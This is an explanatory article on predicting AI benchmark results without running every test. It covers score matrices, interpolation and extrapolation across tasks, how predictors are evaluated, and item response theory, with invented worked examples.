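# Predicting AI Test Results: Interpolating Within Known Tasks and Extrapolating to New Ones

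## Predicting test results instead of running every test

Developers and researchers learn what an AI model can do mostly by giving it a set of questions or problems and counting the right answers. Predicting test results means estimating such a score without running the test, usually from the model's results on other tests and from the results of other models. Researchers borrow methods from the statistics of school and intelligence testing, and from the recommender systems that online shops use to guess what a customer will like. The accuracy of the predictions depends heavily on which results are missing.

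### The score matrix

An item is one question or problem. A task is a set of items of one kind, such as organic chemistry questions, and a benchmark is a published test made of one or more tasks. For instance, MMLU is a multiple-choice benchmark whose tasks include world religions and foreign policy. A score matrix is a table of results with a row for each model and a column for each item, task or benchmark. In the small invented example below, every task has 200 items and each cell gives the percentage of right answers.

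| Model | Algebra | Chemistry | Contracts | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 90 | 80 | 70 | ? |
| Birch | 80 | 70 | 60 | ? |
| Cedar | 60 | 50 | 55 | ? |
| Dogwood | 70 | 60 (20 items only) | ? | ? |

Dogwood, the new model, has finished the algebra task and attempted 20 of the chemistry items, getting 12 right. It has not been tested on anything else.

Real matrices are missing far more scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled only 7.6% of the cells. Merging near-duplicates and dropping the sparsest rows and columns left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled. The filled cells are not a random sample, since popular models on popular benchmarks account for a disproportionate share.

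### Why people predict

For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools such as a web browser. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or roughly $500 for each pairing of model and benchmark. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one pass through PaperBench, in which an agent must replicate twenty machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. A single pass is also weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Running the full set of Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests eight times would cost about $320,000.

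The cost of running a benchmark varies widely between models. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark on earth science and natural hazards, cost $3,271.57 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $42.61 on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Cost also varies between items. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) found that, for the same model, the average item in a task about faulty tables cost 60 times as much to run as an MMLU question on world religions.

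Money doesn't help when nobody has written a test for the intended use. A law firm that wants a model to summarise its own leases won't find that task in any public matrix of test results, so it has to guess from the model's scores on other tasks. Krumdick and colleagues distinguish task-oriented testing, where the task itself matters (such as fixing real bugs in real software), from ability-oriented testing, where the task is a way to measure a broader ability. Few people who look up an MMLU score, for example, care about multiple-choice questions themselves. They assume that answering them draws on abilities that other work also requires.

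That assumption can be checked by measuring what psychologists call predictive validity. A test has predictive validity to the extent that its scores predict performance on something else, as an entrance exam might predict later grades. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the theory to machine learning, treating models as the test takers and benchmark data as the test items, and argues that broader conclusions from a score are justified only under certain conditions. Krumdick and colleagues use predictive validity to compare ways of testing a model. They consider one method better than another if, for the same testing budget, it more accurately predicts performance on tasks left out of the testing.

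Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, shows that this measure can give a different answer from an older one. Zhu used a leaderboard of 421 model configurations (one model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks to test whether the four benchmarks that stand in for paid professional work measure anything that a general score misses. Zhu first looked for a factor specific to those four, meaning a tendency to rise and fall together beyond what they share with the other eight, and found none. Then Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted it from the remaining eleven, using the 96 configurations with complete results. Describing each configuration by three numbers instead of one cut the mean squared error on the four by 0.037, on a scale where the scores have a variance of about 1. The gain is small, it reversed when Zhu switched from linear methods to decision trees, and with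 linear methods it also appeared on the other eight benchmarks. The result is therefore weak evidence that professional work is a separate capability, and better evidence that one overall index discards some information useful for prediction.

### Three kinds of missing result

A predictor is anything that makes the forecast, whether a statistical method, a program, a person or another language model. Suppose a predictor can use the whole invented matrix and must fill in Dogwood's row.

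The easiest gap to fill is the 180 chemistry items that Dogwood has not attempted. Filling it is interpolation, which means predicting a model's results on further items from a task where some of its results are already known. Dogwood got 12 of 20 items right, which suggests a score of 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. The other rows narrow that down. Dogwood scored ten points below Birch in algebra, and ten points below Birch's chemistry score of 70 is again 60. On question-and-answer benchmarks, interpolation can cut computing to a hundredth or less while preserving nearly the same ranking of models, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The article reports a reduction by a factor of only 2 to 3.5 for agent benchmarks, which are more expensive because each item is a long run of its own.

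Dogwood has no results in contracts, though the other three models do, so predicting its score there is extrapolation. Subtracting ten points from Birch's score gives 50, while adding ten points to Cedar's gives 65. The estimates differ because Cedar trails Birch by 20 points in algebra and chemistry but by only 5 in contracts. Such a discrepancy is a model-task interaction, the part of a score that neither the model's general strength nor the task's general difficulty explains. Testing Dogwood on more algebra would give a more precise estimate of its general strength, but it would do little to show whether Dogwood resembles Birch or Cedar on contracts.

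No model has any results in software repair. This is a cold start, the hardest form of extrapolation. The matrix does not show even whether the task is easy or difficult for models in general, so the predictor needs outside information, such as the wording of the task. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) studies how to predict a particular model's score on a new benchmark from only a written description of the benchmark.

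Calibration tasks are those for which the predictor has some of the tested model's results, and target tasks are those for which it has none and must predict them. For Dogwood, algebra and chemistry are calibration tasks, and contracts and software repair are target tasks.

None of these terms has a settled meaning. "Cold start" comes from recommender systems, where it can refer to either a new product or a new customer with a short history (*Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation*, 2026). If models are the customers and tasks are the products, Dogwood is a new customer and therefore a cold start, but here we use the term only for new tasks.

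Papers also use "interpolation" and "extrapolation" in different ways. The definitions above follow Krumdick and colleagues, who distinguish the two by task. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, use "extrapolation" to mean predicting results for stronger models than those the predictor learned from. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) does the same, fitting its methods on the weaker models in a collection and testing them on the top 30%. In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), extrapolation means predicting results for a larger model, or with more worked examples in the prompt, than the data contained.

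The two usages can classify the same prediction differently. Judged by model strength, Dogwood is an easy case on every task, including contracts, because its algebra score falls between Birch's and Cedar's. A model that scored 97 in algebra would be a hard case even on the rest of a chemistry task it had half finished. From here on, "interpolation" and "extrapolation" refer to tasks, and predicting results for a model stronger than any in the data is treated as a separate difficulty.

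### Is anything really extrapolation?

A more basic objection is that no method extrapolates. *Extrapolation in NLP* (Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a dispute over an essay by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had argued that deep learning can only interpolate between its training examples, whereas human-like learning has to extrapolate beyond them. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich replied on Twitter that a method which seems to extrapolate from one kind of case to another is really interpolating, because it uses a representation in which the two kinds no longer differ.

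Mitchell and colleagues counter Dietterich with the example of Edmond Halley, who in 1705 used Newton's law of gravity to correctly predict the return of a comet that orbits the sun about every 75 years, twice as long as any orbital period Newton knew. This example may not count against Dietterich, because Newton's law is arguably the kind of representation he describes, one in which a comet and a planet differ only in a few quantities.

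In their experiment, a small network receives a number from 0 to 31 as five binary digits and has to copy it. It is trained only on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, and then tested on odd ones. A plain linear network fails, with a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers against less than 0.00001 on the even ones. Swapping the codes, so that 0 is entered as 1 and 1 as 0, reduces the error on odd numbers to about 0.00001. Converting the five digits into one ordinary number works just as well, because every odd number except 31 then lies between two training numbers, as 7 does between 6 and 8, and the network can interpolate.

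The evidence so far favours Dietterich, but Mitchell and colleagues call the swap of codes "a cheap hack" because it would fail if more than one digit had stayed fixed in training. Whoever chose the new code also already knew where the problem was. Mitchell and colleagues solved the puzzle without re-coding the digits, by building in the rule that every position obeys the same operation. They conclude that extrapolating beyond the data requires this general kind of structure, which smoothing between neighbouring examples does not provide.

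The objection implies that whether an AI test task is "new" depends on how one describes tasks. The name "software repair" resembles no other in the invented matrix, but the task may lie between algebra and contracts if one describes each task by how much text it involves, how many steps of reasoning it takes and how much specialist knowledge it requires. Someone then has to check whether this description captures what makes models fail, using results that the predictor did not have.

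The definitions by task still hold, because they depend on which cells the predictor has, and that does not change with the description. But they do not measure how different a new task is from the known ones. Predicting a second chemistry exam from a first counts as extrapolation if someone has listed the two as separate tasks, so an error figure for "extrapolation" means little until one knows how the tasks were divided. Another remedy is to collect enough data to turn the problem into an interpolation, which *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025) recommends for machine learning in general. For Dogwood, that would mean running a few dozen contract items.

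### Where the idea came from

Researchers in language processing were predicting scores before the current generation of models existed. In *Predicting Performance for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Xia, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) started from an incomplete table of results for six methods of finding word translations across twelve language pairs. Some columns were mostly empty, and only one pair, English to Spanish, had results for all six methods. The researchers trained decision trees to predict a system's score from features such as the size of its training data and the distance between the languages, and tried this on nine kinds of language task.

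For one of the nine tasks, translating talks into English, they compared the program's predictions with those of ten specialists, each with at least three publications in the field. They measured root mean squared error, a typical size of miss that counts large misses more heavily, in points of BLEU, a translation score that usually runs from 1 to 40. Guessing the average every time gave an error of 12.64. The specialists' error was 9.38 when they saw only the features and 7.29 when they could also see scores for other languages. The program's error was 6.04, and only one specialist did comparably well. All the scores came from a single translation system, so a language whose score was hidden had no other scores to predict from, which made this a cold start.

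The program made poor predictions for data unlike what it had learned from, such as translations from Mapudungun, an indigenous language of Chile and Argentina, into Spanish. Xia and colleagues attributed this to the sentences, which were much shorter than any the program had learned from.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) studies nearly the same question in current models, using mathematics problems in many languages. When its predictor had no results in a language, it still estimated that language's average difficulty to within 3.2 percentage points. The error for a particular model's score in the language was 5.98 points, and some errors were much larger. For example, Apertus-70B scored 23% in English, where the prediction was 75%. The Cedar problem also appears in this real data, where features of the languages explained 92% of the variance between languages but only 23% of the variance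 specific to a particular model in a particular language.

The field also grew out of a proposal about deployed systems. In *Training on the Test Set*, Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022) objected that evaluators reduce test results to averages, from which a user cannot tell how the system will do on the problem at hand. They proposed that every deployed AI system come with an assessor, a second model trained on the system's test results. Given a profile π of the system and a description μ of the situation, the assessor estimates the probability of each result r, written R̂(r | π, μ). Training on test data is normally a serious mistake in machine learning, but here the system being tested learns nothing from it.

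Researchers later built assessors for language models. *100 instances is all you need* (2024) describes an early one, a small model that predicted from the question alone whether a much larger model would answer correctly. This made it possible to reject almost half of the larger model's failures before running it. Assessors can need very little computation. One type in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses features of each item and took about four seconds per tested model on a laptop-class processor. An assessor forecasts results on single items, but averaging its probabilities over a task's items gives a forecast of the task score, which is how Krumdick and colleagues use theirs.

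*PredictaBoard* (2025) measures how predictable a model's results are. It defines unpredictability by the lowest average loss that any assessor in a given family can reach when predicting those results with a limited computing budget and limited information. A model whose results one family of assessors predicts poorly may therefore be quite predictable for another family with better information.

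## How a predictor is tested on hidden results

Researchers test a predictor by hiding some of the results they already have, using it to predict the hidden results, and comparing its predictions with the actual values.

### Ten test models and a set of unseen tasks

Krumdick and colleagues started from a complete score matrix. They ran 65 models from 26 organisations on 109,564 items from 163 tasks and marked every answer right or wrong, giving about 7.1 million results. Earlier collections were incomplete or unbalanced. The Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, covers thousands of models, but most of them are adaptations of a few originals. However, the main part of the new collection leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and most of its items are short questions with a clear right answer.

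Krumdick and colleagues randomly pick ten models to serve as new models and use the other 55 as training models. They repeat this with 20 random partitions so that the outcome does not depend on a single draw. They also randomly divide the tasks into calibration tasks and target tasks. They give the predictor the training models' results on every item of every task. For each test model, they give it only a limited number of results from the calibration tasks, ranging from two to more than a thousand.

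In every task, 128 items are hidden. The predictor never receives a test model's results on these items, and it is scored only on them. Tasks with fewer than 128 items are not scored. When 16 tasks are used for calibration, the remaining 112 are targets. Scores on the hidden items measure interpolation for calibration tasks and extrapolation for target tasks.

This is the easier kind of extrapolation, like Dogwood's missing score in contracts. The predictor has 55 models' answers to the same items it must forecast for the test model, so it can work out which items are hard. The design doesn't test a cold start, so the law firm with its own leases can't assume it will get the same accuracy.

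The predictor gets the revealed results in one of three ways. In the mode that Krumdick and colleagues call prediction, it gets results for a random sample of items. In selection, it chooses all its items at once, as if writing a short fixed exam. In adaptation, it chooses one item, gets the test model's result and uses that to choose the next, as some computerised school exams do. The first mode tests only forecasting, while the other two also test how well the predictor chooses items, so an error figure from one mode is weak evidence of performance in another.

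### A competition that starts cold

Stanford AIMS, a Stanford University research group on AI measurement, organised a harder test. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, included it among its 2026 competitions. According to the group's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, entrants submit code that takes a description of an AI system and the text of a test item, and returns the probability that the system answered the item correctly.

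The October 2026 rules assign whole benchmarks to a private pool, so the organisers' training data contain no system's results on them. The organisers split the items of each private benchmark in half. They reveal 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 results per system and benchmark from one half, and score the forecasts on the other. This produces a learning curve for each predictor. The curve begins with a cold start, where no results are revealed. By 31 results, prediction is close to ordinary interpolation because the predictor has a fair sample of the system's own work on the task.

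In these rules, a "system" is a model together with its reasoning effort and its harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. One model in two harnesses therefore counts as two systems. Each recorded run is predicted separately, so a system that tried an item three times contributes three results to predict.

The organisers run the code on their own platform, block web searches and forbid attempts to recover the hidden results. They allow calls to commercial language models and encourage entrants to train on extra public data. A private benchmark may therefore be more familiar than it looks, if it appeared in a language model's training data or somebody published results on it elsewhere. The zero-result forecasts are a cold start only relative to the organisers' data, since others may already have run the test.

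Submissions closed in November 2026. By early December the organisers had not published a ranking. They had scheduled manual checks of the top entries from 1 December.

### From forecasts to a score

Krumdick and colleagues report the mean absolute error (MAE). For each task, they average the predictor's probabilities over the hidden items and take the absolute gap between that average and the share the model got right. Then they average the gaps over all tasks. Forecasts that are 6 points too high on one task and 4 points too low on another give an MAE of 5 points. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report the median gap instead, arguing that a few large misses would dominate a mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical case, but it does not change however bad the worst predictions get, and one paper's median is not comparable with another's mean.

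The MAE of task scores also doesn't depend on which items the model got right. Other measures assess the prediction for each item, and an invented example shows how much their results can differ from the MAE. Suppose a model gets 110 of a task's 200 items right. One predictor gives 100 easy-looking items a 0.9 probability each of being answered correctly, and gives the other 100 a probability of 0.3. The model gets 80 of the first group right and 30 of the second. Another predictor gives all 200 items a probability of 0.55.

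| Measure | Sorting predictor | Constant 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on the task score (lower is better) | 5 points | 0 points |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Expected calibration error measures whether forecasts come true as often as they should. It groups forecasts of similar size, finds the gap between the average forecast and the share that came true in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to group size. The sorting predictor is off by 0.1 on the easy pile and 0 on the hard pile, which averages to 0.05. The constant is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which items to give the model. A low calibration error therefore matters little unless another measure shows that the forecasts vary in a useful way.

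The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. In the easy pile, the sorting predictor scores 0.01 on each right answer and 0.81 on each wrong one, for an average of 0.17. Its average in the hard pile is 0.21. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability it actually estimates, rather than exaggerating it or hedging towards the middle. The competition computes the Brier score separately for each system.

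AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the forecasts. If the sorting predictor halved all its probabilities, its AUROC would stay at 0.75, but its calibration would get much worse.

Of the two predictors in the table, the constant is better for predicting only the task score, and the sorter is better for deciding which items to send to a person instead of the model.

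The competition has to combine six Brier scores, one for each number of revealed results. Adding one to those numbers gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and its formula treats each doubling as an equal step along the learning curve. With B₀ for the Brier score after no revealed results, B₁ after one and so on, the area under the curve is

[(B₀ + B₁)/2 + (B₁ + B₃)/2 + (B₃ + B₇)/2 + (B₇ + B₁₅)/2 + (B₁₅ + B₃₁)/2] / 5

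Stanford AIMS illustrates this with Brier scores of 0.22, 0.18, 0.145, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.09. The averages of neighbouring scores are 0.20, 0.1625, 0.1325, 0.11 and 0.095, and the mean of those five is 0.140. On an ordinary axis the same curve would average about 0.111, because the stretch from 15 to 31 results would take up more than half of the axis. The doubling scale therefore puts much more weight on forecasts made from few or no revealed results. The average doesn't show the shape of the curve, so a predictor that scored 0.14 at every point, and gained nothing from the revealed results, would get the same average.

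### Simple rules a predictor should beat

The competition's sample entry forecasts 0.5 for every item and scores 0.25 on every system. That score is easy to beat. For a system that gets 90% of its items right, always forecasting 0.9 scores 0.09, even though it ignores differences between items.

For interpolation, the obvious rule is to assume that the score so far will hold, so Dogwood's 12 right answers out of 20 in chemistry give a prediction of 60%. This rule is inaccurate with few results but hard to beat with many. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured it for 93 models on 18 tasks and found an MAE of 29.2 points after one item and 9.2 after eight. A method's large advantage over this rule after one item may therefore mostly disappear by the thirtieth.

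Krumdick and colleagues strengthen the rule by pulling the forecast towards the training models' average on the task, as if the test model had answered five extra items and scored that average on them. The other three models average 66.7% in chemistry, so Dogwood's forecast becomes (5 × 0.667 + 12) / 25, or 61.3%.

A target task has no results to project, so the same formula returns the other models' average. For Dogwood in contracts that is 61.7%, as it would be for any other new model. A predictor can beat this just by accounting for whether a model is generally strong or weak. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore also include a rule that shifts the benchmark's average according to the model's overall standing. In a simple version of this rule, Dogwood's forecast for contracts is 55%, because it is 6.7 points below the other models' average in algebra and in chemistry. Only a predictor that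 beats this rule has learned something about model-task interaction.

Krumdick and colleagues also compare their method with a baseline that is harder to beat, a separate linear regression for each target task. Each regression is fitted on the 55 training models and predicts a model's average score on the target from its results on the revealed items. They call this baseline "somewhat privileged" because it is fitted separately for every target, while their main method must use a single description of each model for all targets. The baseline also needs other models' results on the target, so it can't be used in a cold start.

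### The error that chance leaves

Even a predictor that knew a model's true ability would make errors on the hidden scores, because each score comes from a random sample of items. Suppose a model gets 70% of a task's items right in the long run, and the predictor predicts 70%. On a random draw of 128 items, the model's score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 128), or 4.05 percentage points. The average absolute error is about 0.8 times the standard error, so the predictor's MAE would be about 3.2 points. It would be about 3.5 points for a model that gets half the items right and 2.1 points for one that gets 90% right.

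Krumdick and colleagues express this in terms of squared errors. If θ is the model's true success rate on a task, the expected squared gap between a forecast and the hidden score equals the expected squared gap between the forecast and θ, plus θ(1 − θ)/128. When θ is 0.7, a predictor with a typical error of 5 points about the true rate would appear to have an error of √(5² + 4.05²), or 6.4 points. The added term is the same for every predictor, so comparisons between them remain fair, but they all look less accurate than they are.

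It also limits further improvement. In the test with one calibration task and 128 revealed items, the best method of Krumdick and colleagues had an interpolation MAE of 3.38 points, close to the error that chance alone would produce.

The chance limit is lower for a predictor that has information on single items. The calculation above treats all items alike, but a particular draw of 128 may contain more hard items than usual, and a predictor that can recognise them will lower its forecast. Suppose the model has a 95% chance on half of a task's items and a 45% chance on the other half, so that its overall rate is still 70%. If the predictor has those two probabilities and can identify which half each item belongs to, the variance per item falls from 0.21 to the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, which is 0.1475. The standard error becomes 3.4 points and the MAE about 2.7. In general,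 the variance per item drops by the variance of the item probabilities. If the model always got the same items right and the predictor had a list of them, there would be no chance error.

The predictors of Krumdick and colleagues can estimate how hard a hidden item is because the 55 training models answered it too. When all 55 got an item right, or all got it wrong, the predictors forecast the same result. In a cold start, a predictor has to guess the difficulty from the item's wording.

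Published scores also contain unpredictable noise. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeated runs with identical prompts can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the harness can move a score by more than 5 points.

### How a test can flatter a predictor

Many papers on shortening a benchmark score their predictor against the model's result on the whole benchmark, including the items already revealed. The predictor already knows the results on those items, so including them lowers its measured error. Suppose Dogwood had attempted 150 of the 200 chemistry items, and a predictor missed its score on the remaining 50 by 20 points. The error would be only 5 points when measured over all 200 items. Once the predictor has all 200 results, its error is zero, however bad its method. Krumdick and colleagues show that this also distorts comparisons between predictors that received different numbers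 of items from different tasks, since the reduction in error then varies. They avoid the problem by testing predictors on 128 items that are never revealed.

Near-copies are harder to keep out. If a matrix includes the same model at two settings, a predictor can use the scores in one row to predict the hidden scores in the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that such duplicates would make prediction "trivially easy" and make the matrix look simpler than the models' abilities are. They kept one setting per model and one column per family of benchmarks, which removed 7 models and 12 benchmarks.

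Related models cause problems, as duplicates do. In Krumdick and colleagues' collection, 17 of the 65 models belong to the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Each partition has only ten test models, so at least seven Qwen models are always in the training group when a Qwen model is tested. Helm and colleagues use a stricter test, removing every other model by the same developer from the data whenever they predict a model's score. They describe the resulting errors as conservative. This rule would still leave related models in the data if one company had built its model by adapting another company's.

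Tasks can be related too, and removing a developer's models doesn't address this. Seven of Helm and colleagues' 18 tasks are subjects from one mathematics benchmark and five are translation tasks from another, so a predictor estimating a hidden algebra score can usually use other mathematics scores. Krumdick and colleagues split their tasks at random, although BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard both contain tasks called Boolean Expressions, Object Counting and Word Sorting, and MMLU alone supplies dozens of school and college subjects. When the split separates two related tasks, an easy prediction counts as extrapolation. Keeping related tasks on the same side would give a better estimate of the error on a task unlike the known ones.

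Hiding cells at random makes the test easier for the predictor. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hide half of each model's known scores, and since every model in their matrix has at least 15, the predictor still has about seven or more. Any test of this kind also has to use the well-covered part of the matrix, where there are true scores to check against, although users want predictions for the empty part. Helm and colleagues draw on a public store of results in which only 15% of the pairings of model and benchmark have a score, and 59% of the pairs of models have no benchmark in common. For their test, they took a well-filled block of 45 models and 16 tasks and removed results from it at random. They acknowledge that real gaps depend on the developer, the release date and how well people expected the model to do.

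A predictor can also achieve a low error by skipping cells. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comparison, the ten best entries by median percentage error are all regressions that leave 14% to 26% of the hidden cells blank, because too few models have scores on the necessary pairs of benchmarks. The skipped cells are probably harder to predict, so the errors of these methods can't be compared directly with those of a method that fills every cell. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose a method with full coverage as their default.

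Researchers can also leak hidden results by trying many settings and reporting the one that did best on the test. Krumdick and colleagues fixed the number of abilities in their main method at three after analysing the training results, and kept it there even though other numbers later did better in some tests.

### Credit for spotting what is hard

AUROC needs particular care when it mixes results from many items. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) examines monitors that follow an agent at work and forecast whether the run will fail, so that someone can stop it and save the cost. Recent papers on such monitors often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. In these papers, a "task" is a single problem, such as one software bug, so "within-task" AUROC compares one model's repeated attempts at the same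 item.

One example uses two bugs in Django, a toolkit for building websites. An agent tried each bug ten times, fixing one nine times and the other once. A predictor could ignore what happened in each run and give every attempt its bug's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the hard bug and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs concern the same bug, so the forecasts tie and each pair counts as half. The predictor ranks the remaining pair in the wrong order. The pooled AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100, or 0.90, but among attempts at the same bug it is 0.50, the same as guessing.

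Real collections show the same pattern on a larger scale. In one collection of 80,036 coding-agent runs, a predictor that used only the failure rate of each model-item pair had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. A predictor that used the first five turns of the run had a pooled AUROC of 0.686 and a within-task AUROC of 0.543. The first predictor scored much higher on the usual pooled measure, even though it used no information from the run.

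If a benchmark has 500 items and an agent tries each ten times, then for every run there are nine other runs on the same item and 4,990 on other items. Many of the nine have the same outcome as that run, so they don't form a usable pair with it. Across the main collections, more than 99.93% of the pairs behind the pooled AUROC compared runs of different items or by different models, so a predictor's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same item could hardly affect the pooled AUROC.

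The 0.945 overstates how well a user could predict results on a new item, because the failure rates come from other attempts at the same item. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used only the text of the bug report and the name of the software project, the pooled AUROC was about 0.60. Difficulty is a much weaker signal when it has to be guessed than when it can be measured from other attempts.

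The same problem arises when predicting right and wrong answers for many models and items at once. In a collection with 17 models, a predictor given only descriptions of the items reached a pooled AUROC of 0.826, one given only the model's identity reached 0.568, and one given both reached 0.845. A high pooled AUROC may therefore be little evidence that a predictor can tell where one model differs from another. Scoring each system separately, as the competition does, removes the credit for telling strong systems from weak ones, but a predictor still gains by recognising hard items. Testing for model-task interaction requires comparing different models on the same item or task.

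Some of the monitors also had an advantage in testing that they could not have in use. One published test used the first quarter of each run, which can't be identified until the run is over. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt that monitor and got an AUROC of 0.63 at the one-quarter mark, compared with 0.57 after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run. The final length of the run alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

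Recognising hard items is useful on its own for deciding where to spend money. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under fixed budgets on 250 items. Depending on the budget, choosing items by their estimated chance of success and their cost solved 17 to 49 more items than stopping unpromising runs early. On those items, adding early stopping to that choice began to help only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, and the early monitors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. Within-task AUROC improved later in a run, rising from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten in one collection. It was also higher for weaker agents, at 0.83 for the weakest of the 17 models and below 0.50 for the two strongest.

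## Inferring a model's missing scores from the pattern of known scores

The two main statistical methods for predicting missing results are item response theory, which uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, and matrix completion, which uses scores on whole tasks. Both rely on the fact that scores tend to move together, not on the content of the questions. A model that does better than another at algebra, for example, usually does better at chemistry too.

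### One ability per model

Item response theory (IRT) comes from human testing. It gives each test taker an ability and each item a difficulty, and derives the chance of a right answer from the two. Krumdick and colleagues use a version that also gives each item a discrimination, which is how sharply the item separates strong test takers from weak ones. With θ for ability, δ for difficulty and α for discrimination, the formula is

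P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − δ)))

Suppose a model with ability 1.0 attempts an item with difficulty 0.5 and discrimination 1.5. Then α(θ − δ) is 0.75, and the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75)), or 0.68. A model with ability 0 has a chance of 0.32 on the same item. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the two chances would be 0.56 and 0.44, so a right answer would be much weaker evidence of a strong model.

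This is the two-parameter formula, named for the two numbers that describe an item. The one-parameter version sets every discrimination to 1.

Krumdick and colleagues fit the abilities and the item parameters to the training models' answers, so nobody has to judge how hard an item is. They adjust the abilities and the item parameters in turn until the formula makes those answers as probable as possible. Ability has no natural unit, so they assume that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An ability of 1.0 is therefore roughly one standard deviation above the average training model.

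The formula gives each model a single ability, which puts the models in one fixed order. If Birch's ability is higher than Cedar's, Birch has a better chance of answering correctly on every item with a positive discrimination, whatever the subject. The formula therefore cannot represent Birch as better than Cedar at law but worse at mathematics.

### Several abilities

The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and gives each item a loading on each ability, which is a weight for how much the ability helps on that item. The sum of each ability times its loading replaces θ in the formula. The abilities are the numbers that best reproduce the training models' answers, and someone has to guess what they stand for afterwards by looking at the loadings.

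Krumdick and colleagues modify this into what they call a nested model, in which a general ability g counts fully on every item and the other abilities add to it or subtract from it:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(g + θ₁k₁ + θ₂k₂ − δ)))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's extra abilities, and k₁ and k₂ are the item's loadings on them. For example, a model might have a general ability of 0.5, a first extra ability of 1 and a second of 0. On an item with difficulty 0, discrimination 1 and a first loading of 0.8, its chance of answering correctly is 0.79. If the first loading is −0.8 instead, the chance is 0.43. The general ability alone would give 0.62 for both items, so the extra term captures the interaction between model and task.

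The nested model adapts the bifactor model from 1937, in which each item depends on a general ability and on exactly one ability specific to its task. The bifactor model would be of little use for extrapolation, because a new AI model has no answers on the target task from which to estimate the ability specific to that task. In the nested model, all tasks can share the abilities beyond the general one.

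During fitting, Krumdick and colleagues score each forecast twice, once using all the abilities and once using only the general ability, and take a weighted sum of the two scores. This makes the general ability a better predictor by itself, which keeps forecasts more stable when a new model has answered only a few items.

### From a few answers to a forecast

The item parameters stay fixed once fitted, so only the new model's abilities need to be estimated. The predictor estimates them from the available answers and a prior, which is a starting assumption about what abilities are likely. Krumdick and colleagues base the prior on the average of the training models' abilities and how those abilities vary together.

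A case with one ability shows the steps. Suppose the training models' abilities have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so Dogwood's estimate starts at 0. Dogwood then gets the item from the first example right (difficulty 0.5, discrimination 1.5), and gets a harder one wrong (difficulty 1.5, discrimination 1.5). The estimate is the value of θ that maximises

−θ²/2 + log P(right on the first) + log P(wrong on the second)

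The first term is the prior, which pulls the estimate towards 0. The estimate is 0.66 after the right answer alone, and the wrong answer lowers it to 0.49.

To forecast Dogwood's score on a target task, the predictor puts its estimated ability, 0.49, into the formula for each item. If the task had three items with discrimination 1 and difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, Dogwood's chances of answering them correctly would be 0.82, 0.62 and 0.38, and the forecast score would be their average, 60%. Dogwood has answered none of these items, but the predictor can estimate their difficulties from the training models' answers.

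With several abilities, the prior also describes how they are correlated. If the models in the training set that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in another, evidence about the first also shifts the estimate of the second. A few mathematics answers can then change the forecast for a reading task, but only as far as the correlation among the training models justifies.

Krumdick and colleagues compared how well these methods interpolate within a single task, using the best way of choosing the observed items for each method. The figures are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

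| Method | 2 items seen | 16 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score so far, pulled towards other models' average | 15.2 | 8.5 | 4.1 |
| Linear regression | 10.2 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| IRT with one ability | 8.9 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
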